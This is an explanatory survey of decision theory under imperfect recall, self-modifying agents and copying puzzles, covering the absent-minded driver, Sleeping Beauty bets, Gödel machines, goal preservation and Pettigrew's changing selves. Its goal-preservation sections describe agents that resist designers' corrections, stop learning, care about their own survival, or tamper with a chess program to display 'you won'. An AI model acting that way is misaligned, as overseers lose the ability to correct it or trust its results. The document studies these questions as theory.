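- Generalized double halving counts whole histories. The probability of being in a particular history is its chance of happening, divided by the chance that at least one such decision point occurs. A history with two such points gets no extra weight, and its probability is split equally between them. ("Double halfers" stay at 1/2 even after someone tells Beauty that it is Monday.)

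For the driver with p = 2/3, the rules give these probabilities:

| Where the trip ends | Payoff | Exits faced | Double halving | Thirding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| Second exit (home) | 4 | 2 | 2/9 | 4/15 |
| Motel | 1 | 2 | 4/9 | 8/15 |
| Expected payoff | | | 4/3 | 8/5 |

At an exit, the double halver values the trip exactly as he did at the bar, while the thirder thinks it has become more valuable. Grove and Halpern, whose work Piccione and Rubinstein discuss, noticed that at the bar the thirder would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip, but he would refuse it at the first exit.

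Even so, both rules can support the optimal policy when paired with the right decision theory. Aumann, Hart and Perry's calculation pairs thirding with causal decision theory, because it uses the 3/5 and 2/5 beliefs and holds the act at the other exit fixed. An evidential reasoner who picks a probability q at one exit expects that he uses q at the other too. If he uses double halving, he compares policies by 4q − 3q², the formula he used at the bar, so he also arrives at 2/3.

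Each pairing counts the extra decision point once, either in the probabilities (thirding) or in the effects of the act (evidential decision theory). A causal reasoner who halves does not count it, and would settle on continuing with a probability of about 0.74, which is worth slightly less than 4/3.

The agreement at 2/3 is an instance of a theorem. A policy is stable under a pairing if an agent that follows it never expects to gain by departing from it at the moment of choice. Following earlier work by Oesterheld and Conitzer, Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any single-agent problem of this kind, an ex ante optimal policy is stable under evidential decision theory with double halving, and every policy stable under that pairing is also stable under causal decision theory with thirding. The theorem assumes that the decision points fall into separate groups and that the agent cannot tell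 apart any two points in the same group. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board relaxes this assumption and constructs a case where the best plan is no longer the best thing to do at the moment of action.

### Betting against Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers have tried to settle what Beauty should believe by asking how she should bet, but that depends on how many times she can bet as well as on the odds. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry, describes a driver who in effect tosses a fair coin at each exit. His equally forgetful passenger can buy a $30 ticket at each exit that pays $100 if the car goes past both. Before departure, the chance of passing both is 1/4, so a ticket would lose $5 on average. At the second exit the chance is 1/2, so a ticket gains $20 on average. A passenger who buys at every exit therefore gains −5 + (1/2)(20) = $5 on average, despite learning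 nothing new on reaching an exit.

Hitchcock devised the best-known Dutch book against halfers, a set of bets that guarantees them a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) gives the details. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a bet that returns 30 on tails. At each awakening, she pays 10 for a bet that returns 20 on heads. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and gains 10. If it lands tails, she gains 15 and loses 10 twice. She loses 5 overall either way, even though each bet looks fair to a halfer who follows causal decision theory.

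An evidential halfer avoids the Dutch book by refusing the bet when she wakes. She reasons that if she accepts it now, she also accepts it at any other awakening, so she would gain 10 on heads but lose 20 on tails. Briggs proved in 2010 that evidential halfers and causal thirders are both immune to Dutch books in problems like this one. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halving in the same way, arguing that causal decision theory is unsuitable for the Sleeping Beauty problem.

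Conitzer showed that the escape depends on every awakening being exactly alike. In his variant, Beauty always wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and two fair coins determine the color of her room. The first makes Monday's room white or black. The second makes Tuesday's room grey or the opposite of Monday's color. On Sunday, she can pay 20 for a bet that returns 42 if the second coin comes up "grey". In each white or black room, but not in a grey one, she can pay 24 for a bet that returns 33 if that coin came up "opposite".

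| | "Grey" | "Opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday bet | +22 | −20 |
| First white or black room | −24 | +9 |
| Second white or black room | no bet | +9 |
| Total | −2 | −2 |

Suppose she wakes in a white room. Three of the four equally likely color sequences contain exactly one white room and the fourth contains none, so halfers and thirders should agree that "opposite" has a probability of 2/3. A causal reasoner expects the second bet to return (2/3)(33) = 22, which is less than its price, and refuses. An evidential reasoner thinks that if she accepts in a white room she would also accept in a black one, since the situations are symmetrical. She expects to gain (2/3)(18) − (1/3)(24) = 4 and accepts. She does the same in a black room, and so is certain to lose 2 overall. Conitzer argues that she goes wrong by counting the effects of accepting in black rooms only in sequences that also contain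 a white one. This leaves out the sequence of a black room followed by a grey one, in which accepting loses money.

She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about black rooms. Conitzer replies that this would be unreasonable if, say, a neurological examination had shown that room color has no effect on how she decides. Tewolde and colleagues avoid the difficulty by defining their version of evidential decision theory so that it changes the agent's act only at decision points the agent cannot tell apart. The stability theorem holds under that definition, but the definition leaves out much of what makes evidential reasoning plausible.

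The objection also applies to separate agents who forget nothing. Conitzer describes two Beauties with a joint account who lose money in the same way. One wakes in white rooms and the other in black. He is more cautious about calling them irrational, because groups of rational agents can get bad results.

In a second paper, *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2015), Conitzer drew a more positive conclusion for thirders. Its central theorem is that a causal thirder always maximizes her ex ante expected payoff in "additive" games, where Beauty's acts affect neither the number of her awakenings nor what she knows at later ones, and the payoffs from her acts add up. A causal halfer can fail to do so. Suppose that at each awakening Left pays 3 if the coin landed heads and Right pays 2 if it landed tails. The halfer chooses Left, because half of 3 is more than half of 2, and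 her expected total as judged on Sunday is 1.5. Always choosing Right would have given her an expected total of 2, since tails brings two awakenings.

This is good evidence that thirding fits well with causal decision theory, but it does not prove that 1/3 is the correct belief. A halfer can reply that Beauty, once awake, need not maximize her expected winnings as judged on Sunday. If Beauty is copied instead of woken repeatedly, the right odds also depend on how much each copy values the others' winnings. The driver's case fails the first condition for an additive game, because his acts determine whether he faces a second exit.

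### Stable policies that are not the best

For the driver and other problems outside the additive class, the pairings guarantee that the best policy is stable, but worse policies can be stable too. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a version with three exits, in which only the third has a nonzero payoff, 6. The best policy is again to continue with probability 2/3, which has an expected payoff of 8/9. A driver who always exits gets 0, but a causal thirder has no reason to change, because if he continued just once, he would expect to leave at the second exit and still get 0. An evidential reasoner would change, because he expects a change at one exit to go with the same change at the others.

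Evidential reasoners can also settle on a policy that isn't the best one when a problem includes two decisions that they can tell apart. In another of Tewolde and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses left or right, forgets what it chose, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second choice. The payoff is 1 for two lefts, 2 for two rights, and 0 for a mismatch. Going left both times is stable under both pairings, because changing either choice alone reduces the payoff to 0. Raising the payoff for two rights can make the gap between this policy and the best one arbitrarily large.

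Conitzer used a similar failure as a warning about betting arguments. In his Three Awakenings game, Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Assuming her other two presses are both Left or both Right, pressing Right now gains her $100 in either case. A causal reasoner therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although always pressing Left would pay $200. There is no coin toss, and nobody disputes that she should give each day a probability of 1/3, so her poor result can't be due to a wrong belief. If she can randomize, the best policy is to press Right about 15 percent of the time, which pays about $221 on average. That policy is also stable, but she won't reach it by causal reasoning once she expects to press Right.

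### How hard it is to find a good policy

An agent could compute the best policy in advance and then follow it, but the computation is easy for two exits and hard in general. Tewolde and colleagues show that the expected payoff in any such problem is a polynomial in the agent's probabilities, as 4p − 3p² is for the driver, and that any given polynomial has a problem to match it. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as finding the highest point of an arbitrary polynomial. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given payoff is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. This is true even if all the decision points look alike.

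Policies that are stable under causal decision theory with thirding are easier to find. A policy is stable in this sense exactly when no small change in the agent's probabilities would raise the expected payoff to first order. (For the driver, continuing beat exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), and the numerator is the slope of V.) An agent can therefore search for such a policy with gradient methods, repeatedly adjusting its probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff. Finding one to very high precision is still thought to be intractable in the worst case, but Tewolde and colleagues show that moderate precision takes only polynomial time.

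Stability is harder to check under evidential decision theory, because an evidential reasoner has to compare every possible mixture of acts, while a causal reasoner needs to compare only the individual acts. The difference grows when there are several players. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) proved that there is always a set of policies, one for each player, that is stable in the causal sense, and finding one is about as hard as finding an equilibrium in an ordinary game. A set that is stable in the evidential sense may not exist, and deciding whether it does belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder than NP. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this favors causal reasoning for agents with limited computing power. It may, but the easier search can end at a worse policy, as it does for the driver with three exits.

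The original driver is a fortunate case because his payoff curve bends downward everywhere. It therefore has a single peak, and the only stable policy is the best one. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) proves that it is hard in general even to check whether a game of imperfect recall has this shape.

A driver with perfect recall could tell the exits apart and would get 4 instead of 4/3. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, found that the gain from perfect recall has no upper limit in general, but that one can bound it using features of the problem, such as how many times in a row the agent can face the same decision without knowing it.

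Some of the newest work makes progress by excluding absentmindedness. *Simplifying imperfect recall games* (2025) shows how to turn any game without absentmindedness into an equivalent one with a milder kind of forgetting, for which fast methods exist, although the new game must sometimes be far larger unless P = NP. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) assumes that players always know how many actions came before, which would tell the driver which exit he was at.

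## Agents that rewrite their own program or goals, from 2003

Piccione and Rubinstein's driver could replace the program that chose his exits, but his preferences stayed the same. A computer program may be able to change everything about itself, including its goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presents a design for a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making.

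A Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the environment and need not be good at it. The other is a proof searcher, which works through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof. The searcher's axioms describe the hardware, the machine's initial program, what is known about the environment, the resources that computing uses, and a utility function, such as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now yields higher utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher itself.

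Schmidhuber proved that such a machine does not accept a small improvement that would make it miss a larger one. While the machine keeps its current program, it continues to search, so the utility of keeping that program includes the prospect of finding a better rewrite later. If waiting were better, there would be no valid proof that rewriting now is better. The rewrite that the machine accepts is therefore the best available to it, given its axioms, its resources and its initial way of searching.

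The main limitation comes from Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine has to ignore changes that it cannot prove to be improvements, and in some artificial environments it can never prove any. Schmidhuber thought this should not worry us, since humans can't do much with an unprovable improvement either. That seems hasty, because programmers routinely improve software by testing it, without proving anything. The machine may also have to prove things about a successor that reasons as well as it does, a problem researchers began to study in 2013.

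A Gödel machine can even rewrite its utility function, but only if it first proves that the change is an improvement according to its current utility function.

### The case for goal preservation

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems, whatever their design, would protect their utility functions in this way, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions still pursue it. Omohundro called this a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a summary on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, gives the example of a chess robot that resists being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

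The same summary describes a few exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals. A very poor system might accept payment for adopting a marketer's goals, and a defeated military system might accept a change that preserves some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction. The reasoning behind the rule still holds in these cases, because accepting the change serves the agent's present goals better than refusing would.

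Omohundro's argument was informal. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (submitted 2011, published 2012) gave a mathematical version. In Hibbard's model, the agent's policy picks both an action and the agent's next policy. The agent uses its present utility function to score each pair over the whole future, and takes the best one. Hibbard proved that this agent never changes its policy, and so never changes its utility function, if it discounts the future at a constant rate, changes policy only for a strict improvement, and runs in an environment that can neither read nor alter its program.

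The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent at some point switches to another policy because it scores strictly higher. Then the new policy must do strictly better than the old one after some observation. But by definition, the old policy also picks the highest-scoring act and next policy after that observation, so no policy can do better.

Hibbard justified the third assumption by asking why an agent would go to the effort of changing for no gain. Without that assumption, the proof shows only that keeping the old policy is one of the best choices, so an agent that breaks ties differently might still change.

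### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues removed this assumption and asked which kinds of agent keep their goals. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and either the policy or the utility function it will use at the next step. The environment then returns a percept, which is what the agent observes. The utility at each step is between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies utility received k steps later by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

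Everitt and colleagues let the agent make almost any change to itself at any time, which exaggerates what real systems can do but makes a guarantee of good behavior stronger. They also assume that modifications have no direct effect on utilities or percepts. An agent therefore gets no penalty for rewriting itself, and a rewrite matters to it only because of what it will do afterwards. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a program that plays better after a thousand games may still be following one fixed rule for turning its experience into moves.

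The two kinds of modification are closely related. For any policy in the standard model, there is a utility function that gives 1 when the latest act is the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. An agent can therefore make any change to its behavior by changing its goals.

Let h be the history so far, and let h′ be the history after the next act and percept. The agent now has utility function u and policy π, and its act installs u′ or π′ for the next step. The three ways of valuing the act are

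hedonistic: E[u′(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)]

ignorant: E[u(h′) + γ · V(π, h′)]

realistic: E[u(h′) + γ · V(π′, h′)]

where E is the expected value and V is the value of the rest of the future under the policy in brackets. In the hedonistic formula, V scores each later step by the utility function that the agent will have adopted by then. In the other two, V always uses u. The ignorant agent expects its present policy to remain in charge whatever it changes, while the realistic agent expects the new policy to take over.

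Suppose a program will play two games of chess. In each game it can think hard, which gives it a 0.6 chance of winning, or move at random, which gives it a 0.1 chance. Its goal assigns 1 to a win and 0 to anything else. During the first game, it can replace this goal with one that assigns 1 to every outcome. How it plays would then make no difference to its new goal, so suppose it moves at random in the second game. Suppose also that it thinks hard in the first game either way and that there is no discounting.

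| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of switching | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent scores both games by the easy goal and adopts it. The ignorant and realistic agents both score the future by the original goal. The ignorant agent wrongly assumes that it will go on thinking hard after the switch, so it is indifferent to switching. Only the realistic agent notices that it would lose half a win by switching.

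Everitt and colleagues proved a general result for each agent:

- For a hedonistic agent, it is always optimal to adopt a utility function that assigns 1 to everything. This gives it the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The result also holds for a version that correctly predicts its future behavior, so foresight alone doesn't help.
- For an ignorant agent, replacing one self-modification with another makes no difference to the value of a policy. It may therefore damage itself by accident.
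- If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it actually adopts will act just as well by its original utility function.

The third proof works one step at a time. If a new policy would act worse than the original after some percept that might occur, installing it has a lower expected value than keeping the original, so an optimal agent does not install it. The same argument applies at the next step. Unlike Hibbard's proposition, which covered one optimal policy, the proof covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties.

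A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for example by installing faster code that behaves in the same way. It might even adopt the easy goal in the chess example if it knew that it would keep thinking hard out of indifference, since both options would then be worth 1.2. Everitt and colleagues call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", because performance is measured by expected utility under the original utility function, which is what these agents maximize. Beyond this, the theorem shows that such an agent keeps performing well through any number of rewrites.

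It is less obvious why anyone would build a hedonistic agent. Everitt and colleagues think designers could build one by neglecting the possibility that it will modify itself, since reinforcement learning agents try to have high utility at every time step. A hedonistic agent might not mind being shut down, but it might equally care only about surviving to enjoy its easy goal, which is the case that worries them most.

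The hedonistic agent also compares values from two different utility functions, which expected utility theory does not support. A goal that assigns 1 to every outcome is an affine rescaling of one that assigns 0 to every outcome, and both describe complete indifference. But in the chess example, a hedonistic agent would adopt the first and refuse the second. Its choice depends on a number that has no meaning unless something fixes a common scale for the old and new goals. The realistic agent avoids this problem because it uses only one utility function.

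### What goal preservation does not protect

A realistic agent has no reason to change its goal of winning at chess, but if it defines winning as seeing a "you won" message, it may well cheat by altering the chess program to display one. Everitt and colleagues' theorem covers changes to the utility function, but not changes to the percepts that the function takes as input.

Goal preservation is also unwelcome if the original goal is wrong, because the reasoning that stops an agent from adopting a worthless goal stops it from accepting a better one too. A realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct it. If the designers meant its utility function to change as it learned what they wanted, it will prefer to become an agent that has stopped learning. It may also remove a built-in tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run.

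The theorem also assumes perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) uses the same model to study four kinds of small flaw in agents. An agent might choose acts slightly worse than the best, have a slightly wrong utility function, have slightly wrong beliefs about the environment, or discount the future too heavily. Only the first flaw can get worse as the agent modifies itself.

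Take an agent whose initial choices cost it at most ε in expected discounted utility. The agent gives a loss of δ at step t a weight of only γ^(t−1) at the start, so it can tolerate any loss for which γ^(t−1) · δ is at most ε. At step t, the expected loss can therefore be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)),

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most that anyone could lose. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss is about 0.1 after 22 steps, about 1 after 44 steps, and the full 10 after 66 steps. Tětek and colleagues show that an agent can come close to this limit. In their example, each policy hands over to the next in a long series. The early ones act perfectly, and all those after a certain point earn nothing. With these numbers, an agent could act perfectly for 66 steps and then earn nothing forever, and at the start this would look like a loss of less than 0.01.

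The loss from each of the other flaws stays below a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. If the utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. If the probabilities are wrong by at most 0.01, the loss is at most about 1.65. These three errors of 0.01 measure different things, so the losses are not directly comparable. An agent that chooses perfectly but has a slightly wrong goal will make sure that its successors pursue the same goal, so they will be no further from the right one than it was.

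The result concerns the worst case and assumes that nobody corrects the agent, so it does not show that self-modification makes careless agents degenerate in general. A fixed program that was only required to look nearly optimal at the start could also act well for 66 steps and badly afterwards. Self-modification adds the danger that a program that would be nearly optimal in *every* situation can hand control to one that is not.

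Whether the agent's late losses matter depends on why its designers made it discount the future. If they care ten times less about what happens 22 steps later, they have lost almost nothing. But Tětek and colleagues point out that designers may add a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation. They may then care a great deal about losses that their agent ignores.

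### Giving other selves a say

All of these results depend on the assumption that an agent should judge the future by its present goals, which is much less obvious for people. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) discusses Aneri, who must choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She now values conformity only a little more than self-direction, so police work would frustrate her. But she expects the job to change her values, and police work would then suit her slightly better than conservation work suits her now.

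Judging a change of goals by one's present goals is sometimes plainly silly. Pettigrew's brother hated broccoli and saw no point in learning to like it, because he would then end up eating it. The chess robot objects to checkers for the same kind of reason. The brother's objection is bad because he wants all along to enjoy his food, and only the means of doing so would change. The robot may have no such underlying goal and may value chess for its own sake.

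One response is to score each moment by the values the agent will have at that moment, as the hedonistic agent does. Pettigrew rejects this because it makes changing one's values too easy. Aneri would have to join the police however much it changed her, as long as her new values were slightly better satisfied. The method also has an odd result for a writer who wants to have finished a novel but will stop caring once it is done. It seems perfectly rational for her to write the book, even though she never gets what she wants at the time she wants it.

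Pettigrew's own proposal is to treat a person as something like a corporation, made up of past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self should use its own beliefs, but should score each possible outcome by a weighted average of the utilities that all the selves in that outcome would give it:

U(outcome) = Σ αᵢ · Uᵢ(outcome), where the weights αᵢ add up to 1.

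In the chess example, suppose the program gives weight w to its present goal and 1 − w to its later goal. Keeping its goal is worth 1.2 to both its present and later selves. Switching is worth 0.7 to the present self and 2 to the later one, for a weighted value of 0.7w + 2(1 − w). The program should therefore switch if w is less than about 0.62. It behaves like the realistic agent when w is 1 and like the hedonistic agent when w is 0.

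Pettigrew sets the weights by Parfit's connectedness, and also counts shared values and sacrifices that one self has made for another. A program that has just rewritten its goal could have all of its predecessor's memories and none of its values, so these links may imply different weights.

Judging by present goals requires only one utility function, but it ignores the goals of past selves and treats future selves only as means to the present self's goals. Pettigrew gives weight to the goals of past and future selves, but this needs more assumptions, including that all the selves' utilities lie on a common scale. Without that scale, the "always 1" goal can again be favored because of how someone wrote it down.

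The rule can also give different answers depending on how finely one describes the outcomes. Pettigrew's example is adopting a child who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. In a simpler case with the same structure, a man who adopts is equally likely to get a quiet child or a lively one, and he will come to prefer whichever kind he does not have. His later self assigns 6 to the kind he prefers and −2 to the other. If we treat adopting as a single outcome, his later self, before knowing which kind of child he has, values it at the average, 2. If we list the two kinds of child as separate outcomes, his later self values each at −2, because he always has the kind he likes less. If not adopting is worth 1, the later self's values favor adopting under the first description and not adopting under the second. Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes finely enough to include everything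 that any of one's selves cares about. This removes the ambiguity but requires a lot of knowledge about selves who may never exist.

Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover an agent that follows Pettigrew's rule. The theorem assumes that the utility of an outcome doesn't depend on which modifications the agent has made, but Pettigrew's average depends directly on which goals the agent will have. Such an agent could change its goals without making a mistake by its own standard.

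### Whether a self survives the rewriting

Both approaches assume that we can tell which later selves belong to the agent. Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that this assumption fails if self-modification goes far enough. Ordinarily, we can tell that something is still the same thing after a change by relying on something outside the change. A company can identify a program by its version records, for instance, and a person keeps the same body while their opinions change. But a superintelligent system might be able to rewrite the tests by which it recognizes itself.

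Perrier represents such a system by three operations on its possible states. U updates the system, D applies the tests it uses to tell its own features apart, and R produces its description of itself. Two operations "commute" if their order makes no difference, so U and D commute when UD − DU = 0. The main theorem is that if R is built from D and from operations that commute with U, then UR − RU is a sum of terms that each contain UD − DU. So if the order of updating and testing matters, the order of updating and self-description also matters, unless the terms vanish or cancel out.

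Perrier defines a system as having "unconditional identity" if all three operations preserve the way some nontrivial property divides its states. Otherwise its identity is "supplemental", meaning that it depends on an outside choice about what to hold fixed. Perrier argues that superintelligence requires maximal adaptivity, which leaves no part of the system permanently fixed, so a superintelligent system can have only supplemental identity.

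The mathematics does not establish this conclusion. As Perrier acknowledges, failure to commute restricts which properties all three operations can preserve, but does not rule them out. Yet the paper describes strong self-modification as the case in which no such property exists unconditionally. A system with a serial number that no operation changes is a counterexample. Its updates can rewrite all its tests, and the order of the operations can matter a great deal, but all three operations still preserve the division of states by serial number. The serial number can serve as a basis for identity because Perrier's definition allows any feature that someone takes to constitute identity, including where the system came from.

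The premise about adaptivity also does not distinguish being able to change a part from actually changing it. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent can replace its utility function at every step but has no reason to adopt one that would make it act worse. A superintelligent system might likewise be able to rewrite its tests for recognizing itself but choose not to. Perrier's examples are unclear on this point. The paper first lists the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code and tests the results on benchmarks, as a system that keeps its benchmarks fixed, and later lists it as one that can change the tests it relies on.

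Even if the argument succeeded, it would not prevent an agent from making choices. The realistic agent's utility function can score whole histories without settling whether the program running at the end is the same agent. Hedden's time-slice account doesn't need identity either. The argument is more of a problem for Pettigrew's rule, which needs a list of selves to average over, and for anyone who wants to say that a particular system has kept its values. Perrier notes that when a system forks, several descendants may have an equal claim to be its successor, and only a rule from outside the system can decide between them.

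## What copying does to probability and preference, from 2009

In 2009, two members of LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, argued that standard decision theory runs into trouble when an agent that is about to be copied tries to predict what it will see next. Eliezer Yudkowsky's example casts doubt on the rules of probability, and Wei Dai's on the independence axiom. Both arguments are informal, as are most of the replies.

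### Winning the lottery by copying

Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma* (2009) describes a conscious program that holds a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. ("Anthropic" reasoning takes account of one's own existence as an observer.) The program suspends itself before the draw. If the ticket loses, the computer wakes the program. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies, runs them for ten seconds so that each sees the message "You won!", and merges them back into one. To merge two copies, it compares them bit by bit and deletes the whole program if any pair of bits differs.

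A program that is about to split into one copy that sees red and one that sees green should apparently expect each color with probability 1/2. In Yudkowsky's lottery, a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. If it wins, it is copied a trillion times, and the copies are later merged. If every copy counts equally, winning has a weight of 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 1,000, against about 1 for losing, so the program should be 99.9 percent sure that it will wake up as a winner. It can't feel how many processors it runs on, so it should not notice the merger. Yudkowsky listed five responses and was unhappy with all of them.

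One option is to accept the result. A person could then use a little computing power to steer their future experience toward worlds in which they win the lottery, although everyone else would still see their ticket win only once in a billion draws.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that the program should expect to have won after five seconds, when there are a trillion winners, and to have lost after fifteen, when there is at most one. This conflicts with the law of total probability. With W for winning, L for losing and the number of seconds as a subscript,

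P(W₁₅) = P(W₁₅ | W₅) · P(W₅) + P(W₁₅ | L₅) · P(L₅).

Nobody switches between winning and losing, so P(W₁₅ | W₅) is about 1 and P(W₁₅ | not W₅) is about 0. If P(W₅) is 0.999, then P(W₁₅) must also be about 0.999, not one in a billion.

A more drastic response is to deny that any later experience is one's own. Yudkowsky would then have no more reason to expect to be Yudkowsky in five seconds than to be Britney Spears, and a selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear, because somebody else would hit the ground. This goes much further than Parfit, who denied that identity is what matters but kept the links of memory and intention, which don't connect Yudkowsky to Spears. Parfit's links are reasons to care about a later person, but they don't determine how likely the program is to see a win.

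One could also deny that a trillion identical copies have any more experience than one copy. The chance of winning would then stay at one in a billion. But in a large enough universe, random matter will form brains that have every possible experience, however chaotic. If repetition adds nothing, these freak experiences count as much as ordinary ones that occur many times. The trick may also still work, because the computer could show each copy a slightly different scene, so that there are a trillion different people for ten seconds, and then make them forget the differences before the merger.

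The last response starts from quantum mechanics, where branching preserves the total "measure", the weight that determines probabilities. If a branch with measure 10⁻⁹ splits into a trillion equal branches, each gets 10⁻²¹, and merging them gives 10⁻⁹ again. Splitting and merging therefore can't improve anyone's chances. Yudkowsky did not see what would make a similar rule hold for ordinary computers, since people can switch processors on or move them from one mind to another. A programmer could build the rule into an agent's beliefs, but it would be a design choice rather than a law of physics.

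Dai had been working on such puzzles since 1997. In the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he wrote that he had tried for years to make probabilities of future experience work, and had decided that they should play no role in decision theory for agents that can copy and merge themselves. He thought that probabilities of being at a location had to be dropped too. Suppose the absent-minded driver sees which exit he is at just after choosing. The probability that he will see the first exit should equal the probability that he is there now, so rejecting probabilities of future experience means rejecting probabilities of location as well.

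Giving up these probabilities has a drawback, because people often care about what they expect to experience. Dai asked whether someone who faces torture in an hour should quickly make copies who will escape it. If every copy counts equally, making 99 copies would cut the person's chance of torture from 1 to 1/100, though exactly one person would still suffer. A theory without anticipation gives no such reason to make the copies, but it leaves open what the person should want instead.

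### The trick as a series of trades

Stuart Armstrong restated the problem as trades of chocolate bars in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* (2011), this time with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket. He began with his intuition that, before copying, he would want the best average result for his copies. Each copy would then want the best for itself, or for the survivor if it was about to disappear in the merger. He also expected each copy to reason like a thirder in the Sleeping Beauty problem, giving more probability to worlds with more copies.

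Before the draw, Armstrong would refuse to give up one bar in return for two bars to the merged survivor if he wins, because the expected result is −1 + 2/1,000,000. After the copying, but before seeing the result, he would give up one bar for two if he turns out to have won. A win produces a trillion copies, so he now thinks the odds are a million to one that he has won. His earlier self objects to this second trade because the ticket almost always loses, and the single program that then exists gives up a bar for nothing. The earlier self would therefore pay someone to withdraw the offer, and Armstrong concluded that his intuitions were badly wrong.

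One reader thought this was no worse than amnesia. A person who knows she will soon have a breakdown, during which she will falsely believe she is about to die, might also pay now to protect herself from her later choices. But her later belief is a mistake, while Armstrong's copies know the whole setup and have forgotten nothing. Armstrong also worried that anyone could repeatedly exploit an AI with this flaw.

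The reversal comes from averaging over copies before copying and counting them afterwards, not from copying alone. If the earlier self added up its copies' bars, it would value the second trade at about 10⁻⁶ × 10¹² × 1 − 1, or nearly a million bars, and would agree with the copies. If the copies reasoned like halfers, they would think a win just as unlikely as before and would agree with the averaging self. Each consistent combination counts the extra copies in both the earlier self's valuation and the copies' probabilities, or in neither.

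Readers of Katja Grace's *On the Anthropic Trilemma* (2011) debated whether these probabilities mean anything apart from decisions. One argued that a change in decision theory can offset any change in probabilities, so only the resulting behavior matters. Grace replied that rules such as conditionalization constrain beliefs on their own, and she saw no reason to trust intuitions about good decisions more than intuitions about probability. Another reader pointed out that causal and evidential decision theorists agree about the odds of an ordinary coin toss.

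### Two copies and two vaccines

The usual defense of the independence axiom assumes that only one outcome of a lottery happens. Dai's *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence* (2009) argues that this defense fails for self-locating uncertainty, which Dai called "indexical". An agent may be unsure which of two copies it is, but both exist. What happens to one copy can affect the other, or change what the agent wants for the other.

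In Dai's vaccine game, someone copies a sleeping agent, and the original and the clone wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives vaccine A to whoever presses it, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives vaccine A to the original and vaccine B to the clone. The agent wants at least one of the two to get an effective vaccine. Suppose exactly one vaccine works, each is equally likely to work, and both the original and the clone press the same button.

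| Button | Original gets | Clone gets | Chance that at least one has protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | 1/2 |
| B | B | B | 1/2 |
| C | A | B | 1 |

If each copy instead tossed its own coin to choose between A and B, the chance would be 3/4. Button C is clearly best, but it is less clear how expected utility theory should explain this.

One could treat "I get vaccine A" as an outcome with its own utility. But no number will do, because the agent wants A for itself if the other copy has B, and B if the other copy has A. Dai spelled out the conflict with the axiom in the comments. Let p be the probability of being the original. Applied twice, independence implies that

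pA + (1 − p)A is better than pB + (1 − p)A

exactly when

pA + (1 − p)B is better than pB + (1 − p)B.

Each mixture lists what the original gets, then what the clone gets. The first line is false because giving both copies vaccine A is worse than giving them different vaccines. The second line is true for the same reason, so the agent's preferences violate the axiom.

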